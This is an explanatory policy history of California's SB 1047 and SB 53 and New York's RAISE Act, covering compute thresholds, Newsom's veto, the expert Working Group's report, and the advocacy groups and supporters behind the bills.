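# Safety Advocates and the Frontier AI Laws of California and New York: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

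## The three bills and the groups behind them

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models to publish how they handle the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) that December, and the law took its final form in March 2026 through an agreed set of amendments.

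SB 1047, an earlier California bill, was a precursor to both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The California Legislature passed it in August 2024, and it would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not cause mass harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting among other things that it ignored where and how people use a model. Two of the three organisations that had proposed SB 1047 then proposed SB 53, and the same state senator carried both bills.

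### Frontier models and the compute threshold

The AI industry uses "frontier model" loosely to mean the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. A statute needs a definition that courts can apply, so SB 53 and the final RAISE Act define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a model is general-purpose under SB 53 if its developer trained it on a broad data set and designed it for generality of output, and if it can be adapted to a wide range of tasks.

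SB 1047 also regulated large computing clusters, which it defined as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, the smallest such cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, so one of that size would take weeks.

Legislators use training compute because it is one of the few things about a model that anyone can know in advance. They care about dangerous capability, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A developer knows how much computing it is about to buy, so the law can impose duties before training starts. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, and most start-ups and university laboratories cannot afford enough of it to be covered by the law.

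The computing threshold is still a proxy. In endorsing SB 53, the AI developer Anthropic called 10^26 an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. A fixed threshold can also cover a growing number of ordinary models as computing prices fall. SB 1047 guarded against this by also requiring that the computing cost more than $100 million. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act use a test of company revenue instead. Any company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer, but it is a "large" frontier developer, with heavier duties, only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. SB 1047 would have applied in full to a well-funded young company with little revenue that spent $200 million on a training run above the threshold, whereas SB 53 gives that company only the lighter obligations.

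### SB 1047 as the Legislature passed it

The key term in the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was "critical harm". It covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered casualties or damage on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would have been a serious crime. Other harms of comparable severity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

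Before training began, a developer had to have protections against theft and misuse in place and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant promptly halting the training and every copy of the model it controlled, but not copies already in other people's hands. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that described its protections, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would publish a redacted copy, and the state's Attorney General could ask for the full one.

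Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The restriction on use applied even to a company's internal use of a model it had never sold.

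Courts would have decided what made a risk "unreasonable." The bill listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, none of them conclusive: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company investigated and managed the risks. A company therefore could not meet its duty simply by writing a protocol and following it.

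From 1 January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance, and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The bill also required a senior executive to sign an annual statement of compliance, and developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, among other duties.

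A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the rules. Its seats included one each for the open-source community, the AI industry, and experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The board would have approved or rejected regulations from the state's Government Operations Agency, but would not have licensed models. The agency would have revised the compute thresholds every year from 2027 and set binding standards for audits. An earlier version of the bill was more ambitious. Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, records that the bill's author dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury in August 2024, after advice from industry.

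The bill capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat offence. These fines applied only where a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Accounts of the bill often give the percentages without these limits. If the computing cost $100 million, the maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A developer that failed to publish its protocol risked a court order and legal costs, but not the percentage fine if no harm or imminent danger resulted. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

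### SB 53 and the RAISE Act in outline

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a kind the law lists. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. The law does not ban the release of models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor".

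The RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, called the version that passed in June 2025 primarily a transparency bill. That version required developers to publish safety documents and report incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. But it also barred developers from releasing a model they judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A later rewrite brought the act closer to SB 53.

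### The groups and the legislators

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside organisation that proposes it and works for its passage, and the legislator who carries it is the "author". In New York, "sponsor" means the legislator. National databases also use the word that way, even for Californian bills. These different meanings make the press coverage confusing. SB 1047 had three sponsors in the Californian sense.

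The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco. Its 501(c)(4) tax status lets it make lobbying its main activity. According to Cause IQ, a database of non-profit tax filings, it was formed in July 2023 and had two employees and about $719,000 in revenue that year. It was therefore months old when SB 1047 appeared.

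Sneha Revanur founded Encode as a youth movement called Encode Justice. When she was 18, The Hindu reported that it had close to 900 active members in 30 countries. It is now a professional advocacy group with about ten staff, and says it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies. Nathan Calvin, who spoke for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund on the day of the veto, is now Encode's general counsel.

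Economic Security California Action, the Californian arm of the national Economic Security Project, came to AI from economic policy. Its main causes are guaranteed income, tax policy and corporate concentration. It also favours public options, meaning state-run alternatives to private suppliers, such as California's programme for making cheap medicines. That helps to explain its support for CalCompute, a public computing cluster planned in both SB 1047 and SB 53. In a release from Encode, the group's director, Teri Olle, called CalCompute a public option for cloud computing.

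The Secure AI Project, a policy group concerned with severe risks from advanced AI, sponsored SB 53 with Encode and Economic Security California Action, though it had not sponsored SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored SB 1047, did not sponsor SB 53.

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both California bills and had earlier written the state's net neutrality law. In New York, two Democrats sponsored the RAISE Act, Alex Bores in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate. Bores represents part of Manhattan and worked in the technology industry before he ran for office. Gounardes represents part of Brooklyn and had already sponsored a law restricting addictive social media feeds for children.

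### How a bill becomes law in each state

A California bill goes through committees and a floor vote in one house, then in the other. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote again to concur. In each house, committees that deal with the bill's subject consider it first. A bill that costs the state money then goes to the appropriations committee, which usually places it on a "suspense file" and decides on many such bills in a single day. Bills can be amended at nearly every step, and most of the bargaining is visible in the amendments. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records seven amended versions of SB 53, the last on 5 September 2025, eight days before the final vote.

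After that the governor can only accept or reject the bill as written. He has a fixed deadline, which in 2024 was 30 September for bills passed at the end of the session. The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house but has not done so for more than forty years. Anyone who wants a change therefore has to get it before the last vote, and if the governor stays silent until then, the bill's author has to guess what he would accept.

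In New York, much of the bargaining over a bill happens after the legislature passes it. As MultiState explains, the state constitution gives the governor 10 days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill once she receives it, or 30 if the legislature is out of session. But by long custom, lawmakers hold a bill back until she asks for it, so she can leave a contentious one until the last days of December. Governor Kathy Hochul did this in 2023 with a ban on non-compete agreements. The legislature had passed it in June, and she called for it on 22 December and vetoed it.

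In the meantime the governor can negotiate a chapter amendment. She agrees on changes with the legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor, then signs the original bill, and the legislature passes a second bill that makes those changes to the new law. They range from technical corrections to changes that seriously weaken the text. The legislature is not required to keep the deal, though MultiState knows of no case in which a legislature has broken one. Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one bill in seven. A vote in Albany may therefore settle much less than a vote in Sacramento, because the governor can threaten a veto while offering to sign a milder version.

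### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May 2024 | California Senate passes SB 1047, 32–1 |
| 15 August 2024 | Wiener substantially amends SB 1047 |
| 28 August 2024 | Assembly passes SB 1047, 48–16 |
| 29 August 2024 | Senate agrees to the amended SB 1047, 30–9 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
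| 28 May 2025 | California Senate passes SB 53, 37–0 |
| 12 June 2025 | New York Legislature completes passage of the RAISE Act |
| June 2025 | The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom convened after the veto, publishes its final report |
| 5 September 2025 | Assembly adopts the last amendments to SB 53 |
| 12 September 2025 | Assembly passes SB 53, 59–7 |
| 13 September 2025 | Senate agrees to the amended SB 53, 29–8 |
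| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| March 2026 | The chapter amendment to the RAISE Act becomes law |
| By August 2026 | Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signs SB 315, which requires third-party audits of frontier AI companies |
| December 2026 | Last month before California's first annual reports under SB 53, which begin on 1 January 2027 |

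## How advocates read the 2024 veto and redesigned their bill

After the veto of SB 1047, the bill's sponsors had to work out what Governor Newsom had really objected to, because any new bill would go to the same governor. In his veto message, he raised four objections and also made several statements that the bill's supporters could have made.

### The veto message

Much of the veto message concerned SB 1047's size threshold, which combined computing operations with the cost of training. Newsom (2024) said the key question was whether to regulate by cost and computation or by a system's "actual risks", and he faulted the bill for covering only the largest models. He did not explain how a law could use actual risks instead. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, so a law that applied only to models with proven dangers could not require the tests needed to find those dangers.

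Newsom also thought the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". If the state regulated only the largest models, people might believe the technology was under control while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. Taken literally, this means SB 1047 covered too few models. But in the same passage he worried that the bill would curtail innovation, which is a reason to cover fewer.

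He objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. On this view, a small model that helps run a power grid may need more oversight than a large one that answers customers' questions. That is reasonable for harms such as a faulty medical decision. It fits the harms in SB 1047 less well, because someone who wants a chatbot's help with a biological weapon can ask for it at home, through an ordinary consumer product.

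Finally, Newsom wrote that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of what the systems can do and how fast that is changing. His examples of a better approach to policy were the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks, his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure, and more than a dozen AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days.

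Newsom still agreed with Senator Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". He disagreed that there was no problem to solve, or that California had no role in matters of national security. He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it rested on evidence.

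In his veto message, Newsom did not criticise the heaviest obligations in SB 1047: the audits, the shutdown requirement, the duty of reasonable care and the damages that the Attorney General could seek. He also did not mention that these provisions had been contested.

### How sponsors and commentators read it

Wiener replied the same day in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint release with the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. He complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in evidence, and said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the text. This last complaint has some merit, since Wiener had amended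 the bill heavily in August and Newsom could easily have asked for a different threshold.

Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action went further in the same release, attributing the veto to the power of a "deep pocketed tech industry" that wanted to stay unregulated. Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had opposed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. Newsom had told the paper earlier that month that with such a bill, "it depends on who the last person on the call was", which does not suggest a settled objection to compute thresholds.

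The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, went through Newsom's veto message line by line and concluded that its central argument was a pretext. He thought it was obvious that covering small models too would not have made Newsom more likely to sign. Weeks earlier Newsom had warned of a "chilling effect" on the industry, which Mowshowitz took as concern for small developers. SB 1047 exempted small developers, and Newsom then objected to the exemption. Mowshowitz offered three other explanations: Newsom feared for the industry, lobbyists had persuaded him, or he was considering a run for president. Mowshowitz also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who doubted that anyone in California believed the stated reason.

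Mowshowitz found one commentator, Dean Ball, who took at least some of the veto message as sincere. Ball worried that if Newsom meant it, rules on how AI is used could make every business document each thing it did with AI, as some state contractors in California already had to. Mowshowitz shared the worry and added that such rules would not prevent a catastrophe, because the state cannot control what people do with a model once its developer has published the weights (the numbers that training produces, with which anyone can run a copy).

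Advocates could read the veto in two ways, which called for opposite bills. If Newsom's stated objections to the bill's design were sincere, the sponsors should have drafted a bill that also covered small models, or one that regulated risky uses. If those objections hid a reluctance to put binding safety duties and liability on a Californian industry, the sponsors could keep the size threshold and lighten the duties. Nobody who argued for the second reading had inside knowledge, and the sponsors, having just lost, had reason to think badly of Newsom's motives. He could also have held both kinds of objection.

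### The Working Group's report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state develop workable guardrails. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the group's task as an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, nearly the same wording as the veto message. Three academics led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, and Mowshowitz took her appointment as a sign that Newsom would pursue rules on how AI is used.

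He turned out to be wrong. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. Its eight key principles partly echoed the vetoed bill, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) described the resemblance as surprisingly close. But none of the principles calls for a ban on releasing dangerous models or for new liability, and the group took no position on any particular bill.

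The group largely sided with the advocates on evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that evidence-based policy cannot mean waiting for harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict its effects. It counted simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence. It also found that the case for concern had grown since the veto, based largely on what the companies themselves had reported. OpenAI, for example, had written in April 2025 that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats.

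The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify", meaning that the state should rely on developers' expertise, because they know most about their own models, but others must be able to check their claims. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to the tobacco industry, which suppressed research on its products, and to oil companies, which did not fully share what they knew about the climate. They said they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives, but argued that a company's knowledge of a risk does little for the public unless people outside the company can learn of it.

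The group wanted developers to publish more about how they acquire data, manage risks, protect their models from theft, and test them before release, and about the models' effects once in use. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 large developers on disclosure, gave them an average of 31% on measures to reduce risk and 15% on downstream impact. The group thought publication would often add little to companies' work, because they already produce much of this information for themselves.

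Developers can publish only what they know, so the group called for third-party evaluation, meaning tests by people with no commercial ties to the developer. Companies' terms of service often forbid such tests, and researchers who run them risk a ban or a lawsuit. The group therefore proposed a legal safe harbour, like the protection that outside cybersecurity testers have.

Its advice on whistleblowers addressed a gap in existing law, which mostly protects employees who report illegal acts. An AI company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and an employee who reported it could have no protection. The group suggested that lawmakers consider protecting employees who report a broader range of conduct, including those who report risks in good faith.

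Adverse-event reporting, common in aviation and medicine, means collecting reports of accidents and near misses in one place so that regulators can spot patterns. The group proposed that the state require developers, and allow users, to report. It advised starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because important reports get lost when a system collects everything. Officials could expand the list as they learned from the reports. The group also warned that compliance is low even in mandatory systems.

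That left the question of size, which had dominated the veto message. Bommasani and colleagues described four things that a threshold can measure:

- a property of the developer, such as its headcount
- the cost of building the model, including its computing operations
- the model's performance on tests
- its impact, such as the number of users

A developer can estimate compute before training, unlike test results or user numbers, but the group still had doubts about it as a measure. It concluded that compute thresholds, "if used at all", may work best as a cheap first filter to identify developers that need a closer look, a passage the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted. It was also wary of thresholds based on characteristics of the developer, which "may inadvertently ignore key players" (quoted in Open Legal Blog Archive, 2025), since a small company can build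 a dangerous model.

The group recommended that lawmakers choose a threshold that fits the law's purpose and is easy to change, but it did not propose replacing size with a direct measure of risk, the alternative Newsom seemed to want.

### The bill of early 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 before the report came out, but he kept the first version small. When the Senate Judiciary Committee considered it on 8 April 2025, the bill protected employees of AI developers who reported catastrophic dangers or false statements about those dangers. It also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in SB 1047. It did not require developers to publish a safety protocol, report an incident or hire an auditor.

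The sponsors' argument for the whistleblower provisions was similar to the Working Group's. They said that engineers would probably be the first to know that a product endangered the public, but that their contracts might stop them from disclosing it and existing law might not protect them if the danger was legal. The sponsors added that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting channels, so this part of the bill would turn common practice into law.

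Even this modest bill had a size threshold. It applied only to developers that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing power, which was one of the two parts of SB 1047's test. The sponsors would hardly have reused this kind of threshold six months later if they had believed that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 over its threshold. But they did remove every safety duty that the industry had fought.

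The committee received no letters of opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May. The version it passed contained only whistleblower protection and CalCompute, though later committee papers print that vote above much longer versions of SB 53. MultiState reported that some supporters of AI safety laws were disappointed that the bill lacked reporting and audit requirements.

A small bill had the advantage of keeping a place in the legislative calendar while the Working Group finished its report. Wiener had promised on the day of the veto to engage with the group, and he welcomed its draft in March. It is not clear from the public record whether he planned from the start to expand SB 53, but the final report came out less than three weeks after the Senate vote, while the bill was waiting in the Assembly.

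### The July 2025 expansion

Wiener announced the expanded bill on 9 July. Encode AI (2025) introduced it under a headline about codifying the Working Group's recommendations, and the sponsors quoted in the release repeatedly referred to the group's report. This was a good answer to the objection about evidence, because Newsom could not easily reject the bill for ignoring science when he had asked for the expert analysis and picked the experts. His office had also presented their final report as a framework to help policymakers provide guardrails (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

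The sponsors also stressed that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already publicly promised to do much of what the bill required. Wiener had dismissed such promises on the day of the veto, saying voluntary commitments "are not enforceable". The new bill made them enforceable and asked little else of the companies.

The July text required a large developer to write, publish and carry out a safety and security protocol, which the final law calls a frontier AI framework. The protocol had to explain how the company tested for catastrophic risks, reduced them, protected its model weights and would respond to an incident. For each new model, the company also had to publish a transparency report with the results of its assessments. It had to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. The Attorney General could seek civil penalties for violations, but the July text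 left the amount blank.

The new bill mostly required developers to explain how they handled a danger, whereas SB 1047 had specified what they must do about it. SB 1047 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while the July bill required a developer to publish its reasons for going ahead with a release that would pose a catastrophic risk. SB 1047 also required the ability to shut a model down, but an amendment later in July required a developer only to disclose whether it had that ability. The bill did not set a minimum standard for the protocol. Wiener ended one message about the amendments with "No liability", and MultiState considered the lack of liability the main difference from SB 1047.

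On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the bill with the Working Group's report and found one large gap, the lack of any third-party audit. Wiener agreed to add annual audits from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. He also accepted amendments on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company takes extra precautions. Developers would have to disclose their thresholds, their test results and what they did in response. If an incident posed an imminent threat, they would have 24 hours to tell the appropriate authorities. After these changes, the bill matched the report as follows:

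| Working Group's recommendation | SB 53 after the July 2025 amendments |
|---|---|
| Publish safety practices, security practices and tests before release | Taken up in the protocol and the transparency report |
| Publish how developers acquire data | Left out |
| Publish how models affect the wider economy | Left out |
| Combine mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from others | Taken up; any member of the public could report |
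| Let independent researchers test models under a legal safe harbour | Left out |
| Bring in outside checks on developers' claims | Partly taken up: disclosure of any outside assessments, and audits from 2030 |
| Protect whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Taken up |
| Make thresholds easy to change | Taken up; the Attorney General could redefine "large developer" from 2027 |

SB 53 may have left out training data because California had passed a separate law on it in 2024. It may have left out the wider effects of AI because the Working Group had suggested collecting figures on them from the companies that host and distribute models, and the bill applied only to developers. The missing safe harbour is harder to explain, since it would have cost the state little and the group had made it central to independent evaluation.

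As the committee described the audits, auditors would check whether a company was following its own protocol. The Working Group had mainly wanted outsiders to look for risks in the models, including ones the developer had missed, and these audits would not do that. A company could pass by perfectly following a weak protocol. And if the company chose and paid its auditor, the auditor would have the kind of commercial tie that the group wanted evaluators to be free of.

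The committee also used the report to justify narrowing the definition of a large developer. The July text had covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Citing the Working Group's doubts about compute, the committee added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million. The group had warned about thresholds that measure the developer, as revenue does, but had accepted a revenue test where lawmakers want to spare start-ups, which was the committee's stated aim. The amendment therefore has some support in the report, but it only reduces the number of companies covered and does nothing about the weakness of compute as a measure of danger.

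### Testing the two readings against what Newsom signed

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. The final law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that month, raised the revenue test to $500 million. SB 53 does no better than SB 1047 on the objections about size and false security. Like SB 1047, it does not cover small, specialised models, and it spares some companies that SB 1047 would have regulated in full. It also takes no more account of where people use a model. Newsom had called adaptability critical, yet the final SB 53 leaves any change in the thresholds to the Legislature, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise them every year.

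So three of the four objections in Newsom's veto message cannot have been decisive as written. The changes that separated the two bills were ones the message did not mention. SB 53 has no duty of reasonable care, no ban on release and, as Wiener's office pointed out while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, no new liability for harms caused by AI. Late cuts in September also removed its audit requirement. This supports the view that Newsom resisted binding duties and liability.

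A milder version of the design reading is still plausible. Newsom had complained of "stringent standards" that applied to a model merely because it was large. A crude threshold does less damage when developers who cross it only have to publish a document, and the Working Group's idea of using compute as a first filter rests on similar reasoning. Newsom may sincerely have thought compute too poor a measure to support SB 1047's duties but good enough for SB 53's. If so, his decision to sign still depended on how heavy the duties were.

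The Working Group's report gave a real answer to Newsom's objection about evidence, and it would be unfair to treat that objection as a pretext just because his others look weak.

Newsom's two decisions are too little evidence to tell how much each change to the bill mattered. He never received a bill that combined the report's findings with SB 1047's liability, so nobody knows whether better evidence alone would have persuaded him. Models had also become more capable, and Anthropic had endorsed SB 53. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Newsom had written in 2024 that California might need to act alone if Congress did not, and a year later Congress still had not passed its own law or blocked state ones.

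## The coalition that sponsored SB 53

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the sponsor of SB 1047 with the closest ties to research on catastrophic risk, did not sponsor SB 53, and the Secure AI Project took its place. But two of the Action Fund's staff on SB 1047 went on to represent other sponsors of SB 53, and the founder of the Secure AI Project had led policy work at the Action Fund's parent body.

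### From the Action Fund to the Secure AI Project

*SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits the sponsors of SB 1047 with much of the bill's detail and support. Nathan Calvin, then the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, led its work on the bill with Senator Wiener and Encode, according to Encode's staff profile, *Nathan Calvin*. His colleague Thomas Woodside, a policy analyst, had earlier written technical explainers for policymakers while at a Georgetown University research centre. On Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Precision-Guided Podcast*, Woodside and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice discussed lobbying legislators and amending the bill in response to feedback.

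In August 2025 Calvin and Woodside signed a letter supporting SB 53, Calvin for Encode and Woodside for the Secure AI Project. Nick Beckstead, who founded the Secure AI Project, had been policy lead at the Center for AI Safety. On his personal page, *About Me*, he described the organisation as recently founded in February 2025, a month after Wiener introduced SB 53. Earlier in his career he managed grants at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work.

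The Action Fund's role after the veto is harder to trace. It did not sign the sponsors' letter of August 2025, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not list it among SB 53's supporters that September. The list does include the Center for AI Policy, a separate organisation. The Action Fund also does not appear to have taken a public position on New York's RAISE Act. It may still have helped with either bill in private.

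In spring 2025 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was calling for a registry of cutting-edge AI chips and for chips that stop working in unauthorised countries. It was also calling for "know-your-customer" reporting by providers of advanced models and protection for whistleblowers who disclose AI-related security threats. Whistleblower protection was half of SB 53 at the time, so the Action Fund's published priorities do not explain its absence from the coalition.

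The nearest thing to a comment came from the Action Fund's parent body, the Center for AI Safety, in a newsletter after the final vote. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 but otherwise summarised it neutrally. It described the bill as more likely to become law than its predecessor and did not ask readers to support it. A research charity can do only limited lobbying, so the lack of an appeal means little. Neither the newsletter nor the sponsors' own statements explain why the Action Fund was no longer a sponsor.

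### What each sponsor wanted

The Secure AI Project had the narrowest aim. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes it in *Secure AI Project* as a non-profit that focuses on state legislation to make the largest developers more open about how they guard against severe risks. SB 53 fits that description closely, but the group also wanted more than disclosure. In 2026 it endorsed Tom Steyer for governor of California. In the campaign's *Secure AI Project Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor*, Beckstead named two key policies that SB 53 does not require, mandatory safety testing before release and mandatory minimum safety standards.

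Encode brought youth organising and, after Calvin joined, a lawyer who knew SB 1047 well. Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin*, a speaker's biography from the Harvard research centre, calls him a central figure behind SB 53. Speakers often write such biographies themselves, but his work on both bills makes the description plausible. Encode also worked on the RAISE Act in New York. In July 2025 it launched a political action committee for California, which raises money to influence elections, according to Future Caucus' *Lawmakers Face Mounting Tech Opposition Over AI Rules*.

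Economic Security California Action cared about who owns the computing infrastructure used for AI. Its director, Teri Olle, also supported the safety provisions, but her public statements usually began with CalCompute.

### CalCompute

CalCompute would give researchers and start-ups remote access to a state-owned computing cluster. Universities cannot afford enough computing power to do research on the scale of the largest AI companies. The Assembly committee worried that academics, who normally study whether a new technology is safe, therefore could not keep up with the most advanced AI.

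Olle's group, Economic Security California Action, made a broader argument about economic power. In *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025), it complained that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held most of the infrastructure that AI developers need. It argued that public computing would let people build useful AI tools without going through those companies. When Newsom signed the bill, the group's national affiliate, Economic Security Project, claimed in *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) that CalCompute would "dilute this concentrated market". That would take a very large cluster, and SB 53 provides no money to build a cluster of any size.

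For CalCompute, SB 53 sets up only a planning body, and only if the Legislature funds it. This 14-member consortium within the state's Government Operations Agency must design the cluster and send the Legislature a report by 1 January 2027. The report must cover the cost of building and running the cluster, who may use it and on what terms, and who should govern it. The plan must include a fully publicly owned and hosted cloud platform, with staff to run it and train its users.

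The sponsors described CalCompute differently to different audiences. In their letter of 7 August, which Encode (2025) published, they assured the Assembly Appropriations Committee that CalCompute would not add to state costs because it depended on a later appropriation. A month later, Economic Security California Action told the public, less accurately, that the bill was "creating CalCompute".

The CalCompute provisions gave several groups a stake in the bill. Unions representing affected workers get three of the consortium's seats, as do public-interest advocates such as ethicists and consumer groups. The other eight go to academic and national laboratories and to technical experts. The consortium must also recommend how CalCompute can give priority to the state's existing public employees. It must try to place the cluster within the University of California, which could then accept private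 donations for it.

This helps explain why economic-justice groups and unions supported a bill whose safety provisions deal only with rare disasters. CalCompute was also in SB 53 from the start, before Wiener added the disclosure duties. Economic Security California Action's own statements make the link clear. The link is less clear for the unions, which signed the August letter without giving separate reasons. Unions had also supported SB 1047, but that bill contained CalCompute too, so their support does not show whether they would have backed a bill without it.

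### The wider support

Representatives of 31 other organisations signed the August letter alongside the three sponsors. These organisations included the California Federation of Labor Unions, the District Council of Iron Workers, Common Sense Media (which rates media and technology for families) and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from technology. The sponsors began with costs because the Appropriations Committee deals with money. They argued that fines would more than cover the cost of enforcement if the state had to sue, and that avoiding a catastrophe was worth far more than the bill would cost. In the rest of the letter, they matched the bill's provisions to the Working Group's recommendations.

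By September, the Assembly committee's list of supporters had more than 50 entries, though Encode appeared on it three times under different names. The main kinds of supporter were:

| Kind of supporter | Examples from the September 2025 list |
|---|---|
| Unions | California Federation of Labor Unions; SEIU California; District Council of Iron Workers |
| Child-safety and youth groups | Common Sense Media; Mothers Against Media Addiction; Young People's Alliance |
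| AI safety organisations | Future of Life Institute; Redwood Research; AI Futures Project; Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Privacy and accountability groups | Oakland Privacy; The Signals Network; Tech Oversight California |
| Technology companies | Anthropic; Elicit; Scorecard |
| Universities | University of California |

The list is weak evidence of support for the final text. The bill's last amendments had gone into print only late the previous week, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

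A 24 September letter to Newsom is better evidence, because it was written after the Legislature had passed the bill. Encode (2025) published the letter, which was signed by 23 organisations, mostly child-safety and youth groups. Encode and Design It For Us, a youth group, were listed first. Five signatories, including Suicide Awareness Voices of Education, had not been on the committee's list.

The groups compared AI with social media. They wrote that policymakers fifteen years earlier had not foreseen the harm social media would do, and young people had been hurt as a result. Some social media companies were now leading AI development. The groups argued that with a law like SB 53, the Facebook whistleblowers Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar could have come forward years earlier, and lawmakers would have known what the companies were doing to protect the public.

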